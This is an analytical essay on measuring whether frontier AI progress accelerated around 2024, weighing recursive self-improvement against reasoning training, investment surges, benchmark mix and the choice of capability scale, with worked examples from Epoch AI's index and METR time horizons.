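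Each tenfold increase in reasoning compute seems to bring a roughly equal gain in benchmark scores, at least in mathematics and coding. Growing compute tenfold every four months gives three such increases a year, while growing it fourfold a year gives only 0.6. If growth slowed from the first rate to the second and nothing else changed, the yearly gain from scaling up reasoning training would fall by four-fifths. A complete record would show scores jump, climb steeply and then climb more slowly, but a record that ended during the steep climb would look like lasting acceleration.

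In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord makes the same argument in terms of cost. Suppose reasoning training starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining. The first tenfold increase raises the total cost by 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. The next raises it by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that laboratories had already scaled reasoning training about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million, which is unaffordable. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 from scaling this training.

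Some of the initial jump came from letting models work for longer on each answer. In one comparison of two Claude models, Ord found that reasoning training improved performance somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but that most of the gain came from using about 30 times as much text. A test with no limit on text will therefore record a jump that partly reflects more computation per answer. Evaluators can check for this by comparing models at equal lengths of reasoning. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o3 could match o1 with about a third of the text. This check is incomplete because some models stop improving however long they are allowed to work.

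The low-base argument is a good explanation of why progress could speed up for a year or two without any feedback, but its prediction of a slowdown is less certain. Ord's figures depend heavily on OpenAI's charts for one mathematics competition, and Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on how reasoning training scales. Epoch AI also says that better data or algorithms, rather than compute, may have produced most of the gains. If progress didn't slow when predicted, the cause could be larger pretraining runs, another new method, or AI's help with research. Outsiders would also struggle to tell when the slowdown was due, because laboratories have published little about training compute since 2024.

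### An investment surge

Rapid growth in spending doesn't by itself change the slope of the trend line. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. As in Jones's model, the slope changes only if the inputs start growing at a different rate.

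By their estimates, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points across models, so fourfold annual growth in compute would add roughly 9 points a year. Adding another 3 points a year would require compute to grow about 6.3-fold annually. A single extra doubling, after which compute returned to its usual growth rate, would add 4.5 points once and leave the slope unchanged. A surge in spending can therefore produce either a steeper slope or a one-time jump, depending on whether it continues.

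Spending on extra compute for a final training run affects the next model directly, but spending on extra compute for experiments helps only when researchers discover something and build it into a later model. Experiments may account for most of the spending, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to them. A surge in spending could therefore bend the scores gradually over several model generations, which would look more like feedback than an abrupt change of slope would.

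A laboratory can also use compute earlier than it otherwise would have. Todd considers this a plausible explanation for the results of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026 that seemed to make six months of progress in two months on the company's own index. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. At 15 points a year, the four extra months of progress equal 5 points. A little more than twice the usual training compute would produce that gain, based on the relationship above.

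That calculation shows only that compute could have been enough. Price is an imperfect guide to size, Anthropic's index differs from the ECI, and METR has since argued against compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's faster pace. Later models offer a better check. If Anthropic brought forward future growth in compute, its next few models should gain less than usual until the old trend catches up, whereas after an ordinary level shift, scores would stay above the old trend permanently.

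### A change of tests or training targets

Suppose an index averages equal numbers of coding and image tests. Models gain 20 points a year on coding and 10 on images, so the index rises 15 points a year. If evaluators then add coding tests until coding makes up 80% of the average, the index rises 18 points a year, although the models are improving at the same rate as before. The mix of benchmarks can also affect the slope of the ECI.

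Scores on an index can also accelerate because laboratories change what they train models to do. If a laboratory moves effort from images to coding, scores on an index with many coding tests will rise faster even when the laboratory's total effort stays the same. Retesting old and new models on a fixed set of tasks would remove the effect of new tests but not of new training targets, and the fixed set would eventually saturate.

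Todd found that the two indexes seemed to give conflicting results for Mythos. Outside estimates placed it on Epoch AI's existing trend, while Anthropic's index placed it well ahead. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. But the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures, and Anthropic had anchored its scale to a different version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the difference may come from the conversion rather than the tests.

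Recursive self-improvement could also produce uneven progress. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI rapidly gets better at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms while its broader economic usefulness lags. They think such an acceleration would probably favour tasks with easily checked answers, including coding and much of mathematics. Reasoning training favours those tasks too, so faster gains in coding than in other skills are poor evidence for distinguishing recursive self-improvement from reasoning training.

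The time horizon could also curve upwards even if research moved no faster. Todd describes a common view that models may learn general skills of planning and correcting errors, and that once a model has enough of these skills to complete tasks lasting weeks, it might soon complete tasks lasting months. A reader of his article replied that junior programmers who can handle tasks lasting several weeks don't automatically become as good as senior ones at planning and guiding a large project. If the view Todd describes is right, the upward curve could be much weaker on an index that doesn't measure task length.

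### Three paths that meet after one year

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. In one case, a new training method adds 3 points immediately, and progress then continues at 15 a year. In another, an investment surge raises the rate to 18 a year. In the feedback case, progress follows the earlier formula, x(t) = −(1/k) · ln(1 − rkt), with r = 15 and k = 0.02. These values are illustrative.

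| Points gained after | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 7.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| 3-point jump, then 15 a year | 10.5 | 18.0 | 25.5 | 33.0 | 48.0 |
| Surge to 18 a year | 9.0 | 18.0 | 27.0 | 36.0 | 54.0 |
| Feedback | 8.1 | 17.8 | 29.9 | 45.8 | 115.1 |

All three are near 18 points after one year, so a score taken then could hardly help identify the cause. After two years they are at 33, 36 and about 46. The feedback equation reaches infinity four months after the date in the last column.

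The order of the three paths also reverses, with feedback giving the lowest score after six months and the highest after 18. Its gains in successive half-years are 8.1, 9.7, 12.1 and 15.9 points. A smooth feedback loop would begin with a barely noticeable improvement, so a sudden leap by a single model fits a new method or an unusually large training run better, even though it may feel like the start of an intelligence explosion.

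Halving the feedback strength k to 0.01 gives 35.7 points after two years, almost the same as the investment surge. The two would be about 6 points apart after three years. A two-year record that looks like a simple change in slope therefore doesn't rule out a feedback loop of that strength.

AI's help can also produce the surge path directly. Todd reports an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because research also needs compute, Todd estimates that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Scores that had been rising by 15 points a year would then rise by 18. If AI's help stayed at that level, the scores would look the same as after a moderate increase in spending.

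### When one cause produces another

An investment surge can itself be part of a feedback loop if the money comes from revenue that better AI earned. More customers can also generate more data, which closes the loop by another route. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for when these loops and the research loop together sustain an acceleration. Leaving out data, it adds three terms:

research loop = (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on discovery) / (1 − direct effect of A on discovery)

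training loop = effect of capability on revenue × effect of training compute on capability

research-compute loop = (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on revenue × effect of research compute on discovery) / (1 − direct effect of A on discovery)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, and each effect is an elasticity. The formula assumes that new compute grows in proportion to revenue. Acceleration sustains itself if the three terms add up to more than 1.

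In the earlier example, with a direct effect of 0.4 and an effect of A on capability of 0.5, the research loop came to 0.67, which is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Now suppose that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.5%, 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more research compute raises discovery by 0.3%. The training loop adds 0.25 and the research-compute loop adds 0.125. The three loops total 1.04, which is enough to sustain acceleration. An observer who subtracted all growth in compute as an outside influence would miss the contribution of the two compute loops.

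This result depends on how much compute the extra revenue buys. If a 1% rise in revenue brought only half as much extra compute as assumed, the total would fall to 0.85. Shortages could have that effect. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% annually. At the higher price, the same budget buys 23% less compute. He treats rising prices as a possible sign that better algorithms are making each chip more valuable, but an ordinary surge in demand would also raise prices.

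Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratory budgets depend largely on investors' expectations, not just on revenue. Money invested because the latest model impressed investors is part of the loop, but money invested because credit is cheap or rival technologies look less attractive is an outside input. The scores could be identical in both cases. Interruptions to compute supply might help to separate them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. If cancellations like these slowed a laboratory's growth in compute and its scores kept accelerating after the usual lag, investment would become a less convincing explanation.

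AI could also help researchers find the next training method sooner. Suppose a benchmark score rises 15 points a year, and each new method adds a one-time jump of 3 points. The average yearly gain would be 18 points with one new method a year, 21 with two and 27 with four. Each jump would look like an ordinary level shift, and the feedback would appear only as shrinking intervals between jumps. With only two or three jumps recorded, a shorter interval could easily be due to chance.

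o1 came out five months before Claude Code, so AI probably did little to hasten the arrival of reasoning training. For later methods, the scores can't settle the matter. Laboratories would need to record which ideas came from AI, which experiments it ran, and how long the same work would have taken without it.

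## How the choice of scale affects apparent acceleration

The curvature of a growth record depends on the scale of its vertical axis. Suppose the best model's capability starts at zero and rises by one unit a year. If a chart shows the square of capability, the yearly gains are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and progress appears to accelerate. If it shows the square root, the gains are 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, and progress appears to slow. All three scales rank the models in the same order. If a record always rises, an analyst could choose a scale that makes it a straight line.

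AI researchers usually choose a metric because it ranks models correctly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that a metric can do this even if the sizes of the gaps between models' scores aren't meaningful. A claim about acceleration depends on the sizes of those gaps, so a correct ranking isn't enough to support it.

### One series on three scales

The capability scores below come from Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI stretches and shifts their scale to make the ECI. I calculated the horizons with Ho and colleagues' fitted conversion, horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. The last column uses METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length.

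| Model | Release | Capability | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted success on a one-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | July 2023 | 1.40 | 1.8 minutes | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 | 4.9 minutes | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | October 2024 | 1.97 | 14.7 minutes | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.26 | 42.9 minutes | 96% |

The four models were released seven to eight months apart. Their capability scores rise by a nearly constant amount each time (0.27, 0.30 and 0.29). Their predicted horizon rises by 3, 10 and 28 minutes, so it seems to accelerate, while their success on one-minute tasks seems to level off. These models are a convenient example because their scores are evenly spaced, but the best models across all laboratories did improve faster in 2024.

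Fogelson and colleagues explain why an error rate and a time horizon behave so differently. If a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each step with probability ε, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)^n. The task length at which this chance falls to 50% is roughly 0.69/ε, which grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps, 0.5% gives 138 and 0.1% gives 693.

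Which measure is more useful depends on the job. Fogelson and colleagues compare a software engineer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours with one who wants to delegate the longest task possible. The first benefits less and less from improvements as the agent's success rate nears 100%, while the second keeps benefiting.

### What could justify a scale

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

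The best support for this spacing comes from training compute. Ho and colleagues' fit ignores compute, yet its capability scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so equal steps on the index correspond to multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that this may happen because error rates tend to fall as a power of compute, which means each tenfold increase in compute divides the error rate by about the same number. Under one widely used scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

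This justification assumes that multiplying compute by ten always adds the same amount of capability, which is a convention. It also relies on the ECI's assumption that all benchmarks' scores follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

A scale that is linear in the logarithm of compute may not be linear in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. It is linear in both if a better algorithm is worth the same multiple of compute in small and large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the multiple differs, with pretraining algorithms improving about 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold a year in the largest runs.

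Human task time has a different advantage in that it has a true zero, and two hours are twice as long as one. But using its logarithm as a scale of capability assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They modeled the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could only rise, rather than a straight line.

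The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian predicted success on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their two statistical models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

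Along the flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder, small gains in ability can produce large jumps in the horizon. This problem may have little effect on METR's published trend, however. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability directly, after a simple rescaling, the result almost matched the horizons from a straight-line fit. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. This may change as evaluators add longer tasks. If there is another flat stretch, perhaps between a week and a month, accurately measured horizons could rise sharply while ability rose steadily.

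Compute growth offers another argument for using the logarithm of the horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. They combine this with a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derive that the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to that of compute. However, their model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, so it can't provide a neutral basis for testing whether one has begun.

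### The infinite-horizon argument

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow superexponentially even if AI contributes nothing to research. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, people usually do better on a hard task if they can spend more time on it, while AI scores level off. An AI system that could keep making progress as people do might complete tasks of any length, given enough time. Its horizon would then be infinite even though its skill was finite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives on some date, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially before then.

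For example, suppose skill runs from 0 to 100 and the horizon in hours is skill/(100 − skill). If skill rises from 50 by 10 points a year, the horizon goes from 1 hour to 1.5, 2.3, 4 and 9 hours, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. The horizon's percentage growth rate rises every year even though the pace of research never changes.

The usual explanation for such a curve, which Todd describes, is that general skills such as planning carry over from shorter projects to longer ones. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* calls this plausible but notes that AI systems can already pass many of the short work trials employers use, while being able to do far fewer of the jobs. Success on short tasks predicts success on long ones less well for AI than for people.

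The same essay argues that the infinite-horizon argument begs the question. If exponential growth can't produce superintelligence by a given date, one could just as well conclude that superintelligence won't arrive by then. A superintelligent system's horizon might also be millions of years rather than infinite.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* makes a more basic objection. If every step carries even a tiny risk of an error that the system can't recover from, the system's chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer. With a one-in-a-million risk per step, the 50% horizon is finite, at about 693,000 steps.

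Whether the horizon can become infinite therefore depends on how evaluators define success. METR counts the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators could instead compare AI with people, who also make mistakes. The next table assumes that people make an unrecoverable error on 1% of steps.

| AI error rate per step | Steps at which AI succeeds half the time | Steps at which AI succeeds half as often as people |
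|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 68 |
| 1.5% | 46 | 137 |
| 1.1% | 63 | 686 |
| 1% | 69 | Infinite |

The horizon becomes infinite on the relative measure as soon as AI matches human reliability, but reaching that point has no special effect on the absolute measure. In a passage quoted in the discussion on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, the AI Futures forecasters acknowledge this problem and say it is unclear whether METR's kind of horizon would ever become infinite.

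Hilton, an AI researcher, describes a model in which the horizon need not grow superexponentially. Longer tasks contain more subtasks, so they are more likely to include a very hard one. Suppose a task's difficulty is the highest of n_T random draws and an AI's ability is the highest of n_M draws from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if the highest draw overall is its own, which has probability n_M/(n_M + n_T). This is exactly a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. If the logarithm of n_M rises steadily, as computer chess ratings have tended to, the horizon grows exponentially, which is a straight line on a log scale.

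Hilton also thinks it unreasonable to give much weight, such as more than 5%, to a superexponential fit to METR's existing measurements. One of the forecasters replied that the case for superexponential growth was mainly conceptual and that the data barely distinguished it from exponential growth. The argument for an infinite horizon is weak if the horizon is measured as METR defines it, but the more modest claim that each doubling may become easier than the last is harder to dismiss.

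That claim alone weakens an upward-curving horizon as a signature of feedback, because if doublings get easier anyway, the curve is likely with or without a feedback loop. Even a curve found only in AI research tasks could appear without feedback. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* suggests that work inside AI companies may be unusually easy to divide into short projects, so horizons there could rise faster than elsewhere before AI had sped up any research.

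### Does capability have a natural scale?

A broader objection is that no scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals. Physicists have a theory that defines equal steps of temperature, but no one has a comparable theory of intelligence. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better. Statistical methods like the one behind the ECI improve on raw scores, but they measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and the spacing between their scores still depends partly on the curve they assume.

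Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also gives odd results. METR estimates time horizons of roughly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. On that scale, the gain of about 7 hours from this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon doesn't settle whether the acceleration is real, because both could contain the same distortion. Suppose a model's reliability on each step of a task rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on a one-step test rises by 5 percentage points. On a 20-step test, where any mistake means failure, its score rises from 12% to 36%. If two measures both shift from short questions to multi-step problems as models improve, both could curve upwards while reliability per step improves steadily, even if they have no tasks in common.

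The mix of tasks can distort both records. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning, and METR's tasks come from three suites whose tasks differ in length. The slopes in the ECI's formula should remove much of the distortion from that index, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same basic S-shaped curve. The speed-up in both records is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

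### What survives a change of scale

The objection is strong against arguments from a smooth curve, but some patterns, such as a sharp break in the rate of progress, depend much less on the scale. If capability x is relabelled as f(x), the chain rule multiplies the rate of progress by f′(x). Because x is almost the same just before and just after a break, f′(x) cancels out of the ratio between the two rates, so that ratio is the same on every smooth scale.

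Suppose the ECI has been rising by 6 points a year and suddenly starts rising by 14. At five points per doubling, the horizon goes from 1.2 doublings a year to 2.8. If the horizon is 10 minutes at the break, it is growing at 8.3 minutes a year just before the break and 19.4 just after. On all three scales, the new rate is 2.3 times the old one. Over longer periods the ratio depends on the scale, because the horizon gains about 6 minutes in the year before the break and 60 in the year after. Real scores are noisy, so analysts have to average over such periods, but they can still look for a break at the same date on several scales.

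Relabelling the capability scale can create a false break in the trend if the new scale has a kink relative to the old one. The break would occur at a particular level of capability, so laboratories that reached that level at different times would show it at different times. A surge of investment across the industry would affect them all at around the same date, whatever their level. This test can fail if weaker laboratories adopt a new training method late, just as they reach the level at which the leaders adopted it, because the real acceleration would then also appear at the same level in each laboratory.

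The order in which skills improve is also fairly robust. If coding speeds up sharply in March and legal reasoning in October, smoothly relabelling either scale doesn't change those dates. It is riskier to claim that coding sped up more than legal reasoning, unless both changes are sharp enough to compare their slope ratios.

Comparing when developers with matched inputs reach the same scores can avoid assumptions about the size of the intervals between scores. Suppose two laboratories have the same staff and compute, but only one uses AI in its research. The laboratory without AI help reaches three chosen scores after 12, 24 and 36 months, and the one with AI help reaches them after 11, 20 and 27. Its lead grows from 1 month to 4 and then 9, and relabeling the scores does not change this. Real matches are hard to find because laboratories with similar budgets also differ in data, methods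 and training targets.

Algorithmic efficiency has the same advantage. To measure it, researchers only need to know when two models are equally capable, not how far apart unequal models are. The capability level they choose can still affect the result if algorithms improve faster at large scale.

Cunningham and colleagues give one condition for self-sustaining acceleration in efficiency and another for acceleration in capability. Only the second depends on the capability scale, because it includes a term for how the effect of efficiency on capability changes as efficiency grows. They put this term near zero when capability is the exponential of the ECI, since a 1% gain in efficiency then raises capability by about 6.5% at every level. If capability is the ECI score itself, the same gain raises it by 0.050% at a score of 130 and 0.043% at 150, so the term is negative. A feedback loop only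 just strong enough to accelerate efficiency could therefore accelerate capability on the exponential scale but not on the ECI scale.

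## Curve fits to public benchmark scores

A sudden break in the rate of progress survives a change of scale better than a smooth curve does, so breaks are more useful to look for in public scores. Epoch AI has looked for one in three analyses: a search for the most likely break date in scores up to December 2025, a comparison of eight curves in April 2026, and a trend line for the best models that uses data from 1 September 2026. Progress speeds up in 2024 in all three, but the size and date of the change differ.

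### Eight curves and four measures

In the April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested which kind of curve best predicts scores that were left out of the fit. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from results on individual questions, ranging from school competitions to the research-level problems of FrontierMath
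- an index built from the second version of WeirdML, the machine-learning programming test

The last two use the same S-shaped formula as the ECI, applied to single questions. The WeirdML index also corrects for guessing and for questions where a perfect score is impossible. If guessing earns 10% on a question and the best possible score is 90%, a raw score of 30% counts as 25%, because the model earned 20 of the 80 points available above guessing.

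Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is time in years and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant, or constant before and after the break |
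| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less and less each year |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at time t₀ |

For the time horizon, the reasoning split is an example of stepped-exponential growth, while the last five curves are superexponential whenever their pace rises.

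Epoch AI didn't allow the five smooth curves in this list to bend downwards, so only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown. The list also leaves out the path that a steady feedback loop follows in Burtsev's simplest equation. That path starts out almost like a quadratic and later climbs towards infinity, though less steeply than the hyperbolic curve. The hyperbolic curve's loss therefore doesn't rule out that equation, nor would a win have confirmed it.

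### Predicting scores six months ahead

A flexible curve can fit past scores well by following their random ups and downs, which makes it worse at predicting new ones. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early part of a record and judged it by how well it predicted the later scores, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. The first fits used scores up to June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

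Epoch AI measured error as the root mean square, which penalises large misses disproportionately. Misses of 2, 2 and 2 points give an error of 2.0, while misses of 1, 1 and 4 give 2.4, although both sets add up to 6. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next observation and for windows of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month window as its main test in advance, which matters because different windows could favour different curves.

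Epoch AI also prepared each data series in four ways. One version included only models that beat every earlier model, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, either holding the best score constant until a better model appeared or drawing a straight line between successive record scores. The straight lines prevent a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

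Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon and the mathematics index. Scores jumped when reasoning models appeared, and reasoning models' scores then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several superlinear curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

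Epoch AI decided which curves were close to the best by dropping one observation at a time and checking whether the best curve changed. For daily data, it dropped a continuous tenth of the record instead. A curve joined the "best-performing" group if it beat the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials. If a record has 20 or fewer models, beating the overall best curve once is enough. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate and does not treat it as a formal statistical test.

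The close results are unsurprising over such a short window. In the earlier example with a starting pace of 14 points a year, feedback put the score only half a point ahead of steady growth after six months, which is less than the ordinary differences between models. A statistical power analysis would be needed to estimate how long a record must be to separate such paths.

The reasoning split also had an advantage over its rivals because it included which models had reasoning training as an input, whereas the break in the piecewise line was estimated from the scores alone. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have known which future models would belong in which group. The split's success is good evidence that the two groups followed different trends, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

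WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. This could reflect uneven progress across skills, because models in that test have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

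The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them concentrate on programming and mathematics, and the ECI itself includes mathematics benchmarks. Still, they show that the acceleration isn't limited to one set of tasks.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI tried to date the change in its earlier analysis. It took 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest ECI score to date when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, testing 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024. The top ECI score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

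Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The more lenient criterion favoured two lines by about 13.5 to 1 and the stricter one by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 models 2,000 times, the lenient criterion favoured two lines about 90% of the time and the stricter one 80%. This is fairly strong evidence for a single change of pace over no change. Epoch AI did not compare two lines with smooth exponential growth in the ECI.

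The estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

For its September page, Epoch AI used the approach that performed best in April, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. These fits gave the rates of 14 and 6 points a year. The next table compares the three analyses.

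| Analysis | ECI scores used | Lines | Earlier pace | Later pace | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint search | December 2021 to December 2025 | Two, which must meet | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| April 2026 comparison | From March 2022 | One for each type of model, with a jump allowed | – | – | About 2 to 3 across three measures |
| September 2026 trend | From 2023 to August 2026 | One for each type of model, with a jump allowed | 6 | 14 | About 2.3 |

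Much of the difference comes from how the analyses treat the jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the September page's line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and its line for other models is at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals four months of progress at the later pace. A fit whose two lines must meet can't include a jump, so it has to account for those points by making the second line steeper or starting it earlier. This helps explain why the later pace is 15.5 points a year in the analysis with joined lines and 14 on the September page.

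The choice of starting date affects the estimate of the earlier pace. The breakpoint search includes the climb from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about 7 points in a year. The September page begins with GPT-4, which scored 3 points above the line Epoch AI fitted through it and its successors. Such a high starting point makes later progress look slower. But the older scores are less certain, and Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122.

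Refitting the index adds smaller differences. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in the breakpoint data and 153.3 in September. Changes of this size have little effect on a multi-year trend, but they matter more when judging whether one new model departs from it.

The time horizon gives a smaller acceleration, 40%, and a later date, October 2024. The acceleration may be smaller because of the baseline period, since the METR scores listed with the breakpoint analysis go back to GPT-2 in 2019. The horizon doubled about 1.9 times a year from GPT-2 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 1.5 times a year from GPT-4 to the same model. It then doubled about 3.0 times a year up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The pace therefore increased by a factor of about 1.6 if the baseline starts at GPT-2 and 2.0 if it starts at GPT-4. These ratios are calculated from endpoints, not full fits,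 but they show that a 40% acceleration and a doubling of pace can describe much the same recent progress.

### The timing argument

Both break dates, April and October 2024, came before Claude Code and before there was clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. New models also reflect research from the months before their release, so AI would have had to speed up research even earlier to cause the acceleration. A research feedback loop is therefore very unlikely to have started it.

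The timing of the change in the ECI is a poor match for reasoning training, though that seems a natural alternative explanation. Epoch AI says the change "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, but the best break date is five months before the first reasoning models came out. Even the late end of the 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before their release. If timing counts against feedback, it should count against reasoning training as well.

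One possible explanation is that the method puts the break too early. If the September page is right, scores jumped by 4.7 points in September 2024 and then rose 14 points a year instead of 6. Extended backwards, the steeper line would meet the shallower one in early February 2024. A fit that requires the lines to meet could therefore place the break anywhere from February to September, so one might expect an April date even if nothing unusual happened before September.

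The scores also suggest that something changed before reasoning models arrived. Among models without reasoning training, the top score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose 3.5 points in less than four months, reaching 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. That is about 11 points a year, and models without reasoning training kept up this pace until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The average of 6 points a year therefore covers a long period of little progress followed by much faster gains.

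But the pause may reflect who held the record more than the pace of research. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, and OpenAI took over a year to improve on it substantially. Anthropic's models were catching up throughout. Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024 and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 that October. Anthropic gained about 11 points a year in the first interval and 12 in the second, with no clear break in the spring of 2024. Its pace rose to about 14 points a year between October 2024 and November 2025, after it adopted reasoning training.

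Those early scores are uncertain (the 90% interval for Claude 2 is 113 to 124), so Anthropic's apparent steadiness could be partly luck. Even so, the sequence shows how the trend in the best score at each date can steepen when rivals overtake the leading laboratory. Part of the acceleration in April 2024 may have arisen this way, as rivals caught up to GPT-4 and then overtook it without improving any faster than before.

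The time horizon fits reasoning training better, since its break in October 2024 came a month after the first reasoning models. Reasoning training is a good explanation for the jump that autumn and for some of the faster progress afterwards. It can explain the gains in spring 2024 only to the extent that laboratories were already using more reinforcement learning in ordinary models. Investment and a closer race between laboratories could also have contributed.

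The argument against feedback is stronger than the argument for reasoning training because it does not depend on the exact date. But it applies only to the start of the acceleration, and feedback could have become important by 2026.

### Was the line straight until mid-2026?

Epoch AI expected the scaling of reasoning training to slow by about 2026. If that scaling had been the only source of faster progress, progress should have slowed once it did. The September trend shows no such slowdown. It includes 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and the one farthest from the straight line, GPT-5 Pro, is 2.2 points away.

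There are slight signs that the rate of improvement rose. A line fitted to the first seven of those models, from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, climbs 12.7 points a year. A line fitted to the other six, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, climbs 17.4. But GPT-5 Pro's low score accounts for some of the difference, because it pulls down the end of the first line. Without that model, the first line climbs 14.0 points a year. The dividing point was also chosen after looking at the scores, which makes a difference easier to find.

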